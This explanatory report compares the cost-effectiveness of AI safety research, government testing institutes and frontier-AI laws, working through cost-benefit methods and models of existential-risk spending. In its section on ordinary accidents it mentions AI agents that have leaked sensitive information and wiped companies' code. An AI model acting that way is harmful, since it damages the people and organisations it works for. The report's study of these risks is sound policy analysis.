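# Comparing AI safety research and regulatory mandates by cost-effectiveness

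## The options and the arithmetic of ranking them

AI safety is the work of preventing harm from artificial intelligence, ranging from everyday failures of commercial products to catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over a powerful system. Governments, companies and charitable funders can pay for better tests and for research into making AI systems behave as intended. Governments can also run public testing institutes or pass laws that require developers to test, document and report at their own expense. Comparing the cost-effectiveness of these options means asking how much safety each provides relative to its cost.

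Health economists and transport planners have compared options by cost-effectiveness for decades, but the practice is new in AI safety. Much of the difficulty there lies in establishing, before estimating anything, who pays for each option and whether choosing one rules out another.

### The options

*Alignment research* is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. In one branch, interpretability, researchers try to explain a model's behavior from its internal computations. Every developer can adopt a working technique at little extra cost, but many projects don't produce one.

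*Evaluation research* is research on measuring what AI systems can do, and are disposed to do, before and after release. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives typical questions, such as whether a model offers real help to someone developing a bioweapon and whether a foreign model contains a hidden backdoor. A measurement improves safety only if someone acts on it, such as a government or a developer that delays a release.

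*Public testing institutes* employ evaluators inside government, where they can draw on classified information. The US institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws through June 2026. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most documents still use the name CAISI.

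A *mandate* is a legal duty on AI developers or users to test, audit, document, report or secure their systems.

These options overlap. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Federation of American Scientists' plan for a much larger CAISI, assigns 40 to 60 percent of the staff to technical research, including alignment and interpretability. A budget line for "testing" may therefore be half research, and an analyst comparing testing with research has to decide which one to count that half under.

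### What the laws require

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify these companies by revenue and by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The table draws mainly on a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR last updated the comparison in July 2026.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Main duties | From when |
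|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; send the state quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Much as in California, with a more detailed framework, registration with the state, and incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
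| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | Much as in California, with incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly independent audit of compliance | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, through its Code of Practice | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, with exceptions in both directions | Assess and reduce risks; evaluate models, as a rule with outside evaluators; secure them; report to the EU's AI Office before release; report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

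Most of the recent news comes from New York. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week later the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to the compliance guide in National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. CSIS found no whistleblower protections in the New York act, an exception that METR's summary does not mention.

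The European Code of Practice binds only the companies that sign it, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The AI Act binds every company above the threshold, so Meta, which declined to sign the Code, has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. Mandates also require quite different amounts of work. The Code goes further on testing than the American state laws do. It recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before a release, and it calls for outside evaluators for each new frontier model unless the developer can show that the model is about as safe as an earlier one. The state laws mostly require a company to write, publish and follow its own safety rules.

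CSIS lists the audit in Illinois's SB 315 as mandatory third-party evaluation, a provision that legislators removed from both the California and New York bills before passage. METR reads the statute more narrowly. On its reading, the auditor checks whether the developer followed the required procedures but is not directed to judge whether the models are safe. METR's reading follows the wording section by section and looks right. SB 315 therefore should not be credited with the benefits of independent safety testing, which it does not require.

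No comparable federal mandate exists. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September and had promised by early December to hire outside auditors before the end of the year. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, a new federal task force has 120 days to report to the president, and its questions include whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches. A draft House bill would preempt many state AI laws, which could remove some of the table's American rows.

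### What public testing costs

Public testing has the clearest price of the options, though sources differ on the budget. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, out of at least $55 million for AI research and measurement at NIST. Federal Budget IQ quotes the wording, and a group of House members repeats both sums in the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The Institute for Progress puts the centre's 2026 budget at about $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan from a government modernisation fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. That fiscal year ended in September, and in November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gave the yearly allocation as $10 million, about one-eighth of what the British counterpart receives.

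CAISI's budget may grow. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of NIST slides, shows a request to raise it from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026) was still a committee draft on 12 November. A House bill would authorise $20 million a year through 2032, but the money would still have to be appropriated. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal, conceding that nobody could yet say how much the centre needs.

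The Institute for Progress listed the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to CAISI, estimated staff for each at roughly $350,000 a person all in, and added support staff, overhead, outside contracts and computing. By its estimate, a "limited" centre that runs basic evaluations would cost $26 million a year, and an "equipped" one that carries out every task would cost $84 million. The Federation of American Scientists estimates $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up. The one-eighth ratio in the Associated Press comparison implies a British budget of about $80 million. These figures are similar but not independent, because the Institute for Progress checked its staffing against the British institute and asked people at evaluation organisations what such work requires.

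It also calls the $84 million an "exceptional return on investment" and points out that a single F-35A fighter costs about as much. This compares two costs, but calculating a return also requires a measure of benefit, which the estimate doesn't include. What the centre achieves also depends on more than its funding. The Associated Press reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and unpublished tests can inform only the officials and companies that see them.

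### Three ways to set cost against benefit

*Cost-effectiveness analysis* compares options by the amount of one chosen benefit each yields per unit of cost, without pricing that benefit. Write ΔE for the benefit with the option minus the benefit without it, and ΔC for the cost on the same footing. Then

cost-effectiveness = ΔE ÷ ΔC

A cost-effectiveness ratio gives the benefit for a given amount of money, such as "two units per million dollars". Health economists usually invert it and report the cost per unit. The benefits of all the options have to be measured in the same unit. If the benefit of research is measured in papers and the benefit of a law in incident reports, someone has to convert one into the other before the two can be ranked.

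*Cost-benefit analysis* puts costs and benefits in money and asks whether benefits exceed costs, and by how much. With v as the price of one unit of benefit,

net benefit = v × ΔE − ΔC

When the effects last several years, the analyst calculates this for each year and discounts the later ones. If the unit is an expected death prevented, v is the value of a statistical life, about $10 million in the United States. Cost-effectiveness analysis does not require choosing v, but it therefore cannot show whether even the best option is worth its cost.

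*Break-even analysis* calculates how large an uncertain benefit would have to be to justify a known cost. It is useful when the cost is fairly clear but the benefit is close to guesswork.

All three need a baseline, because only costs and benefits that would not have occurred anyway count. Suppose a company publishes a safety framework to satisfy California. New York's act then adds only the costs and benefits of the extra detail and faster reporting it requires. The voluntary federal accord raises the same issue for Illinois. If the companies do hire outside auditors on their own, some of the costs and benefits of SB 315's audits are no longer attributable to the law. Analysts on both sides of the argument tend to make this adjustment only for costs or only for benefits.

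### The next dollar and the average dollar

*Marginal cost-effectiveness* is the benefit of the next dollar spent, as opposed to the average benefit per dollar so far. The example below illustrates the difference with the two versions of CAISI, using the Institute for Progress's budgets and invented benefits.

Suppose the limited centre yields 60 units for $26 million and the equipped centre yields 100 units for $84 million. The equipped centre averages 1.2 units per million dollars, but upgrading to it from the limited centre adds 40 units for $58 million, or 0.7 per million. A research programme that yields 1 unit per million is therefore less cost-effective than the equipped centre on average, but more cost-effective than the upgrade, which is what a funder who already has a limited centre would be buying. With these numbers, the sensible order is to fund the limited centre first, then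 the research, and then the upgrade.

Returns to spending usually diminish because managers do the most useful things first, but not always. The Institute for Progress thinks that staff working on backdoors and on resistance to deliberate attack "could scale much further before hitting diminishing returns". Some projects also yield little until they are complete. The Federation of American Scientists wants an isolated computing facility secure enough to hold the weights of proprietary models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). A half-built facility would protect nothing, so the marginal benefit is close to zero for the first hundred million dollars and then jumps.

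### Whose costs count

When a funder pays for research, its grant is most of the cost. With a mandate, one body decides and another pays, and the cost-effectiveness ratio can change by a factor of thirty depending on whose costs are counted.

In an invented example, a state passes a reporting law that yields 20 units of benefit. The state spends $4 million a year to administer it and recovers that money through fees on developers. Besides the fees, developers spend $36 million on staff and auditors. Users lose $20 million because some products arrive late. The law would not have passed without a campaign on which a foundation had spent $2 million.

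| Standpoint | Costs it counts | Total | Units per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| State treasury | Administration less fees | $0 | No ratio (division by zero) |
| Foundation | Its campaign | $2 million | 10 |
| Developers | Compliance and fees | $40 million | 0.5 |
| Society | Compliance, administration, users' losses, campaign | $62 million | 0.32 |

The fee counts only once in the total cost to society, because it transfers money from developers to the state without using up resources. Fines work the same way. METR notes that Illinois requires developers to pay a pro-rata share of its administrative costs before they may operate a frontier model there.

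Comparing this law with a research grant that yields 1 unit per million gives two opposite rankings, both correct, depending on whose costs are counted. The campaign for the law is ten times as cost-effective as the grant if only the foundation's spending counts, but the grant is three times as cost-effective as the law when all of society's costs are included.

A legislature deciding on the law should count all of society's costs. The choice is harder for a foundation, because it is limited by its own budget. The cleanest approach is to keep the foundation's dollars in the denominator and subtract everyone else's losses from the benefit, which requires putting a dollar value on each unit of benefit. At $2 million a unit, the $60 million that others lose is worth 30 units, more than the 20 the campaign produces, so the campaign does more harm than good. At $4 million a unit, the same loss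 is worth 15 units, leaving a net benefit of 5. The campaign then yields 2.5 units per million dollars of the foundation's money, well ahead of the research. A funder that wants to compare grants with laws therefore cannot entirely avoid pricing the benefit, although the appeal of cost-effectiveness analysis was that it seemed to make this unnecessary.

### When a ranking by ratio works

Suppose a single decision-maker has one budget and wants the most total benefit from a list of options. If she can buy any amount of each option, and none affects what the others yield, the best plan is to rank them by benefit per dollar and fund from the top until the money runs out. Moving a dollar from a lower-ranked option to a higher-ranked one that still has room for funding raises the total. The options also have to be small relative to their field, because a very large purchase drives up wages or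 uses up the good projects, so later dollars buy less benefit than earlier ones.

Two hypothetical options show what happens when these conditions are not met. Option A costs $10 million and yields 20 units, while option B costs $100 million and yields 100. The last column uses a value of $2 million per unit.

| Option | Cost | Units | Units per $1 million | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | 20 | 2 | $30 million |
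| B | $100 million | 100 | 1 | $100 million |
| A ten times over, if possible | $100 million | 200 | 2 | $300 million |

A has the better cost-effectiveness ratio, but B has the greater net benefit. If A and B exclude each other and A is available only once, B is the better choice, because its extra $90 million buys 80 more units at $1.125 million each, and each unit is worth $2 million. If a unit were worth less than $1.125 million, A would also have the greater net benefit. If A can be repeated at the same yield, ten copies of it are much better than B. If each copy yields half as much as the one before (20, 10, 5 and so on), the total never reaches 40 units, and B is again the better choice. If the options don't exclude each other and the budget covers $110 million, buying both is best.

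The case matters because A resembles a grant to a research group and B a national law. Grants and laws usually don't exclude each other, since a legislature can fund an institute and pass a mandate in the same session. But legislators sometimes combine them in one bill. Obernolte has drafted a bill with Lori Trahan that would, according to Roll Call, give CAISI a permanent basis in law, preempt many state AI laws and add federal provisions on frontier model safety. A legislator deciding on that bill has to compare whole packages by net benefit, because the cost-effectiveness ratios of the parts don't show which package is better.

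The assumption that options are independent also fails, probably more often. Auditors need evaluation research to know what to test and how, and evaluation researchers need access to models, which a law can provide. Suppose, again as an illustration, that an audit law and a research programme cost $20 million each and yield 10 units each alone, but 35 units together. Each alone yields 0.5 units per million, so a ranking by ratio would put a third option that yields 0.8 first. With $40 million to spend, though, the pair yields 0.875 per million. Illinois is the nearest real case. Its audits check only procedure, and a requirement to audit safety itself would be worth more once auditors had tests they could trust. New York is already combining a law with research. A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate AI systems independently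 and help the state review the companies' frameworks, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes.

Debates most often take for granted that the options share a single budget. A dollar that a developer does not spend on complying with SB 53 stays with the developer, and may go to safety research, computing, or shareholders. If a mandate ranks below research, a legislature has grounds to drop it only if the money would move to research or the mandate is not worth its cost.

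### Two rougher methods

Funders often have to choose before anyone can estimate ΔE at all. Many of them, particularly in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity by evidence, score whole problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. It looks like a checklist, but with careful definitions the terms multiply out to benefit per dollar:

(benefit ÷ percent of the problem solved) × (percent solved ÷ percent increase in resources) × (percent increase in resources ÷ dollar)

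When the three factors are multiplied, the middle quantities cancel, leaving value per additional dollar. In an invented example, solving one percent of a problem is worth 10 units, a one percent increase in resources solves 0.05 percent of it, and current spending is $50 million, so another $1 million is a two percent increase. The result is 10 × 0.05 × 2 = 1 unit per additional million dollars. If current spending were $500 million, the same million would yield 0.1 units.

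Neglectedness is therefore a proxy for diminishing returns. If tractability stays constant as spending grows, each doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem. That may be a fair default for a broad field of research, but it does not fit a secure facility that is useless until finished. The result also depends on what counts as resources. Another $1 million is a ten percent increase on CAISI's $10 million, but only about one percent if the British institute's budget is included, as it should be to the extent that British findings serve American purposes.

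Mandates fit the scheme badly because a law has no obvious stock of "resources already devoted" to it. An analyst can use advocates' campaign spending instead, but the result then measures a funder's return on advocacy and leaves out the developers' costs.

The other common method is structured expert scoring. A panel agrees on criteria and weights, each expert scores the options independently, the panel discusses the differences, and the experts score again. An option's total is the weighted sum of its scores. In an invented example, the criteria are size of benefit, feasibility and speed. Research scores 8, 5 and 2 out of ten on these, and a mandate scores 5, 6 and 8. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, research ranks first by 6.2 to 5.8. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the same scores put the mandate first by 6.2 to 5.3.

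The scores have no natural unit, so dividing a total by cost does not give benefit per dollar. Adding also lets a strong score on one criterion make up for a zero on another, so a quick, feasible measure with no effect can still get a decent total. Multiplication avoids this, which is one reason to prefer the three-factor product when its factors can be quantified. Scoring is most useful for showing where a panel disagrees. If two experts give a mandate 2 and 9 for size of benefit, the gap deserves more of the panel's time than the average of 5.5.

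## What a reduction in catastrophic risk is worth

The examples so far used "units of benefit" as a placeholder. There are at least five real units for measuring the benefits of AI safety, and each suits only some comparisons.

| Unit | What it can compare | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths averted | Any options that save lives, including AI safety, road safety and malaria nets | Ages, injuries, property |
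| Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are years of life weighted by health | Options that save people of different ages or prevent illness | Property and disruption |
| Percentage points of catastrophe probability | Options against the same catastrophe, such as alignment research and a security mandate that both lower the risk of losing control of AI | Smaller accidents |
| Accident losses avoided, in dollars | Options against everyday failures such as outages, data leaks and fraud | Harms that nobody has priced |
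| Intermediate outputs, such as quality-adjusted research years, audits or incident reports | Options that produce the same output, such as two training programmes for researchers | Whether the output makes anyone safer |

Percentage points are the natural unit for comparing research with mandates that address the same catastrophe, but the comparison needs a defined catastrophe and time period. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, count any event that kills at least 5 billion people. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates that the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century is about 5 percent, but the chance of one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects is 0.1 percent. Reductions also need to be labeled as relative or absolute, because cutting a 10 percent risk "by 5 percent" could leave 9.5 percent or 5 percent.

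### From percentage points to dollars

Analysts usually convert a reduction in the risk of death into dollars using the value of a statistical life. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists infer such amounts from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, from purchases of smoke alarms and bike helmets, or from surveys. The U.S. Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, so the customary $10 million is somewhat low.

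One percentage point of risk that everyone dies amounts to 3.3 million expected deaths among 330 million Americans. At $10 million per death, removing that risk is worth $33 trillion, slightly more than the country's yearly GDP of about $31 trillion. This stretches the method a long way, because the choices behind the $10 million figure involve risks about a hundred times smaller, and because people can't pay more than they have. The $33 trillion also excludes everyone outside the United States. Still, it is a rough ceiling on what Americans should pay, for their own sake, to remove a percentage point of risk.

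### Jones's model

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up economic activity worth about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so similar spending might be reasonable. Jones does not rely on this comparison, because the pandemic was short and he sees little reason to think that 4 percent was the right amount.

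He then values a life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person, which is roughly $85,000. If the danger arrives within two decades, that would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year, provided the money removed the whole risk.

It probably wouldn't, so Jones adds a function that links spending to risk:

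δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk of extinction with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, x is spending per person, N is the number of people, and α determines how quickly the risk falls. The first term is the risk that remains at any level of spending. The second shrinks as spending grows, with diminishing returns. Jones sets α using ξ, the share of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a full year's GDP. In his baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent and φ and ξ are both one half, so spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk, lowering it from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. The model assumes that the danger arrives once, after ten years.

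People then choose how much to spend. They should stop when the last dollar costs as much well-being today as it protects in the future:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the well-being lost by consuming a dollar less. On the right, −δ′(x) is the fall in risk from one more dollar, V is the value of future life, and β discounts it because it comes later. Rearranging gives the share of income to spend, s:

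s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × (discounted value of future life ÷ current consumption)

The new term η is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by one percent. With figures Jones considers cautious, the right side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 percent. The 180 is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000 per person.

The full model gives much larger answers. Each row below changes one assumption.

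| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

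The best amount to spend is lower if the spending is either more or less effective than in the baseline, because less money is enough when it works very well and more isn't worth spending when it works badly.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random, including a risk anywhere between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent, usually because the risk was small and hard to reduce. Fewer than 2 percent of the runs fell in between. These shares depend on the ranges that Jones chose, so they aren't the probability that large spending is justified.

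### A problem with the size of the results

The percentages are hard to reconcile with the prices they are based on. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP, about $31 trillion, removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk. If removing a full point is worth $33 trillion, that reduction is worth only about $8 trillion. Even the first dollars spent, which remove more risk than later ones, cost about $90 trillion per point, so on these numbers the best amount to spend would be zero.

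The length of the period seems to explain the gap. People in the model give up consumption every year for ten years, but the equation appears to include only one year of that loss when comparing it with the benefit. Solving it that way reproduces the published percentages. In the baseline, counting all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. Every row of the table then drops to zero except the last, which drops to about 5 percent.

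With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, the corrected calculation supports spending about 8 percent of GDP a year. A very large budget may well be justified, but only if the risk is higher, or reducing it is cheaper, than Jones's baseline assumes.

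Even if the total were right, it would not show what to spend the money on. The model has a single category of spending, so a dollar for interpretability research, a dollar for a government tester and a dollar of compliance cost all reduce risk equally in it. In his slides from August 2025, Jones labels the argument "Incomplete so far: how effective is mitigation?" and leaves open which strategies to choose, including whether to tax AI chips to fund safety research. Gilson (2026), reporting on the work for Stanford's business school, notes that Jones doesn't fully describe the policies he has in mind.

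The total budget may not limit which options a government can choose. In slides, Jones calls spending $100 billion, about a third of a percent of GDP, straightforward to justify. That is more than a thousand times the $84 million that the Institute for Progress estimates for a fully equipped CAISI. With a budget of that size, a government could fund every option discussed here, and would run out of researchers and good projects long before it ran out of money.

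### How effective is the spending?

The most serious objection to Jones's estimate is that he assumed the effectiveness of the spending, ξ, rather than measuring it. He responds with simulations that vary ξ from 0 to 0.99. These show how much the estimate depends on ξ, but not which value is right.

Shulman and Thornley also had to assume it, and they were far more optimistic. They propose that the US government spend up to $400 billion over ten years on measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, which they expect to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That is $4 trillion per percentage point, less than a twentieth of the cost per point of the first dollars spent in Jones's baseline, although their definition of a catastrophe is broader than extinction.

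The rest of Shulman and Thornley's calculation is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The catastrophe they consider would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so reducing its probability by 0.1 percentage points saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the transport department's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounted at 7 percent a year, the benefit is worth $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive.

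The margin nearly disappears when the benefit is measured in QALYs. The same reduction is worth about $412 billion at $100,000 per QALY, and half that at $50,000, a threshold researchers often cite for medical treatments. Shulman and Thornley consider the lower threshold outdated and think many of the measures would pass it anyway.

Shulman and Thornley defend the estimated risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points by imagining a large set of possible worlds that differ in the ways we are uncertain about our own. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of these worlds, and they think 0.5 points is a better estimate. That seems a fair judgment about a broad package. It helps much less with evaluating a particular grant or law, because they allot at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance and don't say how much of the 0.1 points that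 money would buy.

### When the price of a life drops out

Fortunately, ranking two options often doesn't require a price for the benefit. Suppose, as an illustration, that a research programme and a mandate each cost $100 million. The research lowers the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points and the mandate lowers it by 0.002. At $10 million a life, their benefits to Americans are $33 billion and $66 billion. At $5 million, both figures halve. The mandate is twice as cost-effective either way, because the same price multiplies both benefits:

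(v × ΔE₁ ÷ ΔC₁) ÷ (v × ΔE₂ ÷ ΔC₂) = (ΔE₁ ÷ ΔC₁) ÷ (ΔE₂ ÷ ΔC₂)

People who disagree about the value of a life, or about how many people a catastrophe would kill, can still agree on how to rank the options if they agree on how much each one lowers the risk and what it costs.

If the mandate also deprives people of some of the benefits of AI, the ranking again depends on the dollar value placed on a life, as it did in the example of the foundation's campaign. Suppose the mandate delays useful products and users lose $20 billion. After subtracting that loss, the mandate's benefit at $10 million a life is still larger than that of research, at $46 billion compared with $33 billion. At $5 million a life, research is ahead by $16.5 billion to $13 billion. The ranking changes at about $6 million a life, which is below the official American figures but within the range that Jones used.

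Some of the lost benefits could be lives. In earlier work, which Jones summarises in his slides, he asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept for economic growth of 10 percent a year. The answer was 33 percent under one common assumption about how quickly extra income loses its value, and 2 percent or less with more caution about risk. But if AI also halved death rates from disease, even the cautious people would accept about 25 percent, since it makes little difference to them whether they die of cancer or of AI. Jones warns that these results are neither predictions nor recommendations (Stanford GSB, 2024).

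When a policy would prevent some deaths and cause others, an analyst can subtract one number from the other without putting a dollar value on either. In the example, the mandate prevents 6,600 expected American deaths and the research prevents 3,300. If the mandate delayed medical advances that would have saved 4,000 people, its net benefit would be 2,600 lives, and research would be the better choice. An analyst who compared only percentage points of risk would leave out the 4,000 deaths from the delay.

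### Ordinary accidents

Comparing options that address different harms also requires a common price. Many of the failures a mandate prevents may be everyday ones, while alignment research often aims to prevent catastrophes.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) makes a case for managing AI risk that doesn't rely on extinction. He uses the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts interact quickly and closely. Companies are now adding AI agents to many such systems, and agents have already leaked sensitive information and wiped companies' code. Each accident may be far from catastrophic, but together they could cancel out much of the benefit from AI.

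Jackson describes four futures with the same large benefits from AI and progressively higher accident costs, from occasional small losses to damage that far exceeds the benefits. In the two middle cases, he assumes that a country that adopts advanced AI late has accident costs 5 percent lower than the country that adopted it first. The late adopter eventually overtakes the leader in total net benefit.

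Such a small advantage can matter when accidents cost almost as much as AI yields. If, in a hypothetical case, AI yields 100 a year and accidents cost 96, the leader keeps 4. A late adopter whose accident costs are 5 percent lower keeps 8.8, more than twice as much. With a ten-year head start, the leader has gained 40, and the late adopter catches up a little over eight years after starting. If accidents cost only 20, however, the same percentage cut raises the yearly gain from 80 to 81, and catching up takes 800 years.

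The argument is therefore strongest when accidents consume most of the benefit. Jackson doesn't estimate how close the world is to that point. His figures are notional, and his example leaves out the cost of the measures that produce the 5 percent. His argument does support different spending from Jones's. He emphasises how people deploy AI more than how developers build it, which favours incident response and preparation by companies, infrastructure operators and local governments.

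Comparing such measures with catastrophe prevention requires a dollar value for reductions in extinction risk. At $33 trillion per percentage point, avoiding $1 billion in accident losses is worth as much as lowering extinction risk by 0.00003 percentage points. Anyone who believes that research can lower the risk by more than that for the same cost should prefer the research.

### Cheaper ways to save lives

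Another objection is that $10 million is far more than it costs to save a life. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates in *Our Top Charities* that the malaria nets it funded from 2022 to 2024 cost an average of $5,500 per life saved. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post about Jones's paper, argued that global health charities could save about 2,000 times as many lives for the same money.

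The post's author replied that Jones was following standard government practice, which is to value Americans' safety by what they would pay for it. That is a good answer for a US agency, but it doesn't help a foundation that can spend its money anywhere and values all lives equally.

Such a foundation should count lives worldwide for both options, which narrows the gap considerably. Shulman and Thornley's package would save at least 5 million lives in expectation if it lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points, at a cost of $80,000 a life. With their preferred 0.5 points, the cost falls to $16,000. Malaria nets are still cheaper by a factor of 3 to 15. To match them, a programme would have to lower extinction risk for about $440 billion per percentage point. Some AI safety projects may do so, since individual projects can be much more cost-effective than the average of a $400 billion package,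 but neither paper identifies them. The comparison with nets affects whether a foundation should fund AI safety at all, but not how research ranks against mandates, because both are compared with the same alternative.

### Future generations

The estimates are much higher if they include future people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed that Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives. On that assumption, lowering the risk of extinction by one-millionth of one percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation, and almost any safety programme would look more cost-effective than malaria nets.

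In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that calculations like this exaggerate the benefit in three ways. One is that Bostrom's tiny reduction applies to the total risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century would have to stay below about 1.8 in a million. People today can lower the risk in their own century, but they have little control over the millions of centuries after it.

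Many calculations also ignore other dangers. People who survive an engineered pandemic may still die out from another cause, so preventing the pandemic saves fewer future lives than it seems to. One of the original models for a $250 billion biosecurity programme put its cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad reworks this estimate. If the total extinction risk is 20 percent per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme lowers the risk only in the present century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. Thorstad's benchmark for global health charities is about $100.

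Finally, he corrects the number of future people. Birth rates are falling, and he cites a projection that only 20 to 30 billion more people will be born. That is roughly three times the present population, whereas Bostrom's figure is more than a million times the present population.

Defenders of the larger totals can reply that the risk is unusually high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If so, surviving this century would secure a long future, and Thorstad's first two corrections would matter much less. He accepts that much depends on this hypothesis but doubts that it is true. His corrections are logically sound, so the disagreement is mainly about how dangerous later centuries will be and how many people will live in them.

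Shulman and Thornley would keep these totals out of government budgets for a different reason. A government that gave future people that much weight would have to impose extreme costs on present citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters wouldn't accept it. They would instead let the government spend whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people. Even $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year, which they think could pay for extensive refuges for survivors of a catastrophe.

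The number of future people doesn't affect the ranking of two options that prevent extinction in the same century, just as the value of a life doesn't. It matters a great deal when one of the options prevents accidents instead. If 25 billion future people count as much as the present 8 billion, the reduction in extinction risk worth as much as preventing $1 billion in accident losses is about a quarter of what it would be if only present people counted. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives, it is smaller by a factor of more than a million, and preventing ordinary accidents would hardly ever rank first.

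## What alignment and evaluation research buys

Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research requires knowing both what a lower risk is worth and how far a given budget lowers it, and nobody can observe the second directly. For alignment research, analysts have counted how much research the money buys but have not estimated how much that research reduces risk. Evaluation research is easier to value because a test's value is how much it improves somebody's decision, and decision theory has a standard way to calculate that.

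### Counting research in years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit unrelated to the government's CAISI, published cost-effectiveness models of programmes that draw people into safety research. The models measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of work, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, done now by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work has to be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them.

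Any other kind of work counts for more or less than this standard. Over a career, one participant in a programme produces

QARYs = E × A × ∫ h(t) × r(t) × p(t) × d(t) × s(t) dt

E is the weight of the person's job, which is 1 for a scientist, 10 for a professor, and 0.1 for an engineer or doctoral student. A is ability relative to the average. The integral runs over 60 years and multiplies the share of time spent on research (h), the relevance of the topic (r), productivity relative to the person's peak (p), a discount for later work (d), and the probability that the person still works in AI (s). The analyst calculates this total with and without the programme, then multiplies the difference by the number of participants.

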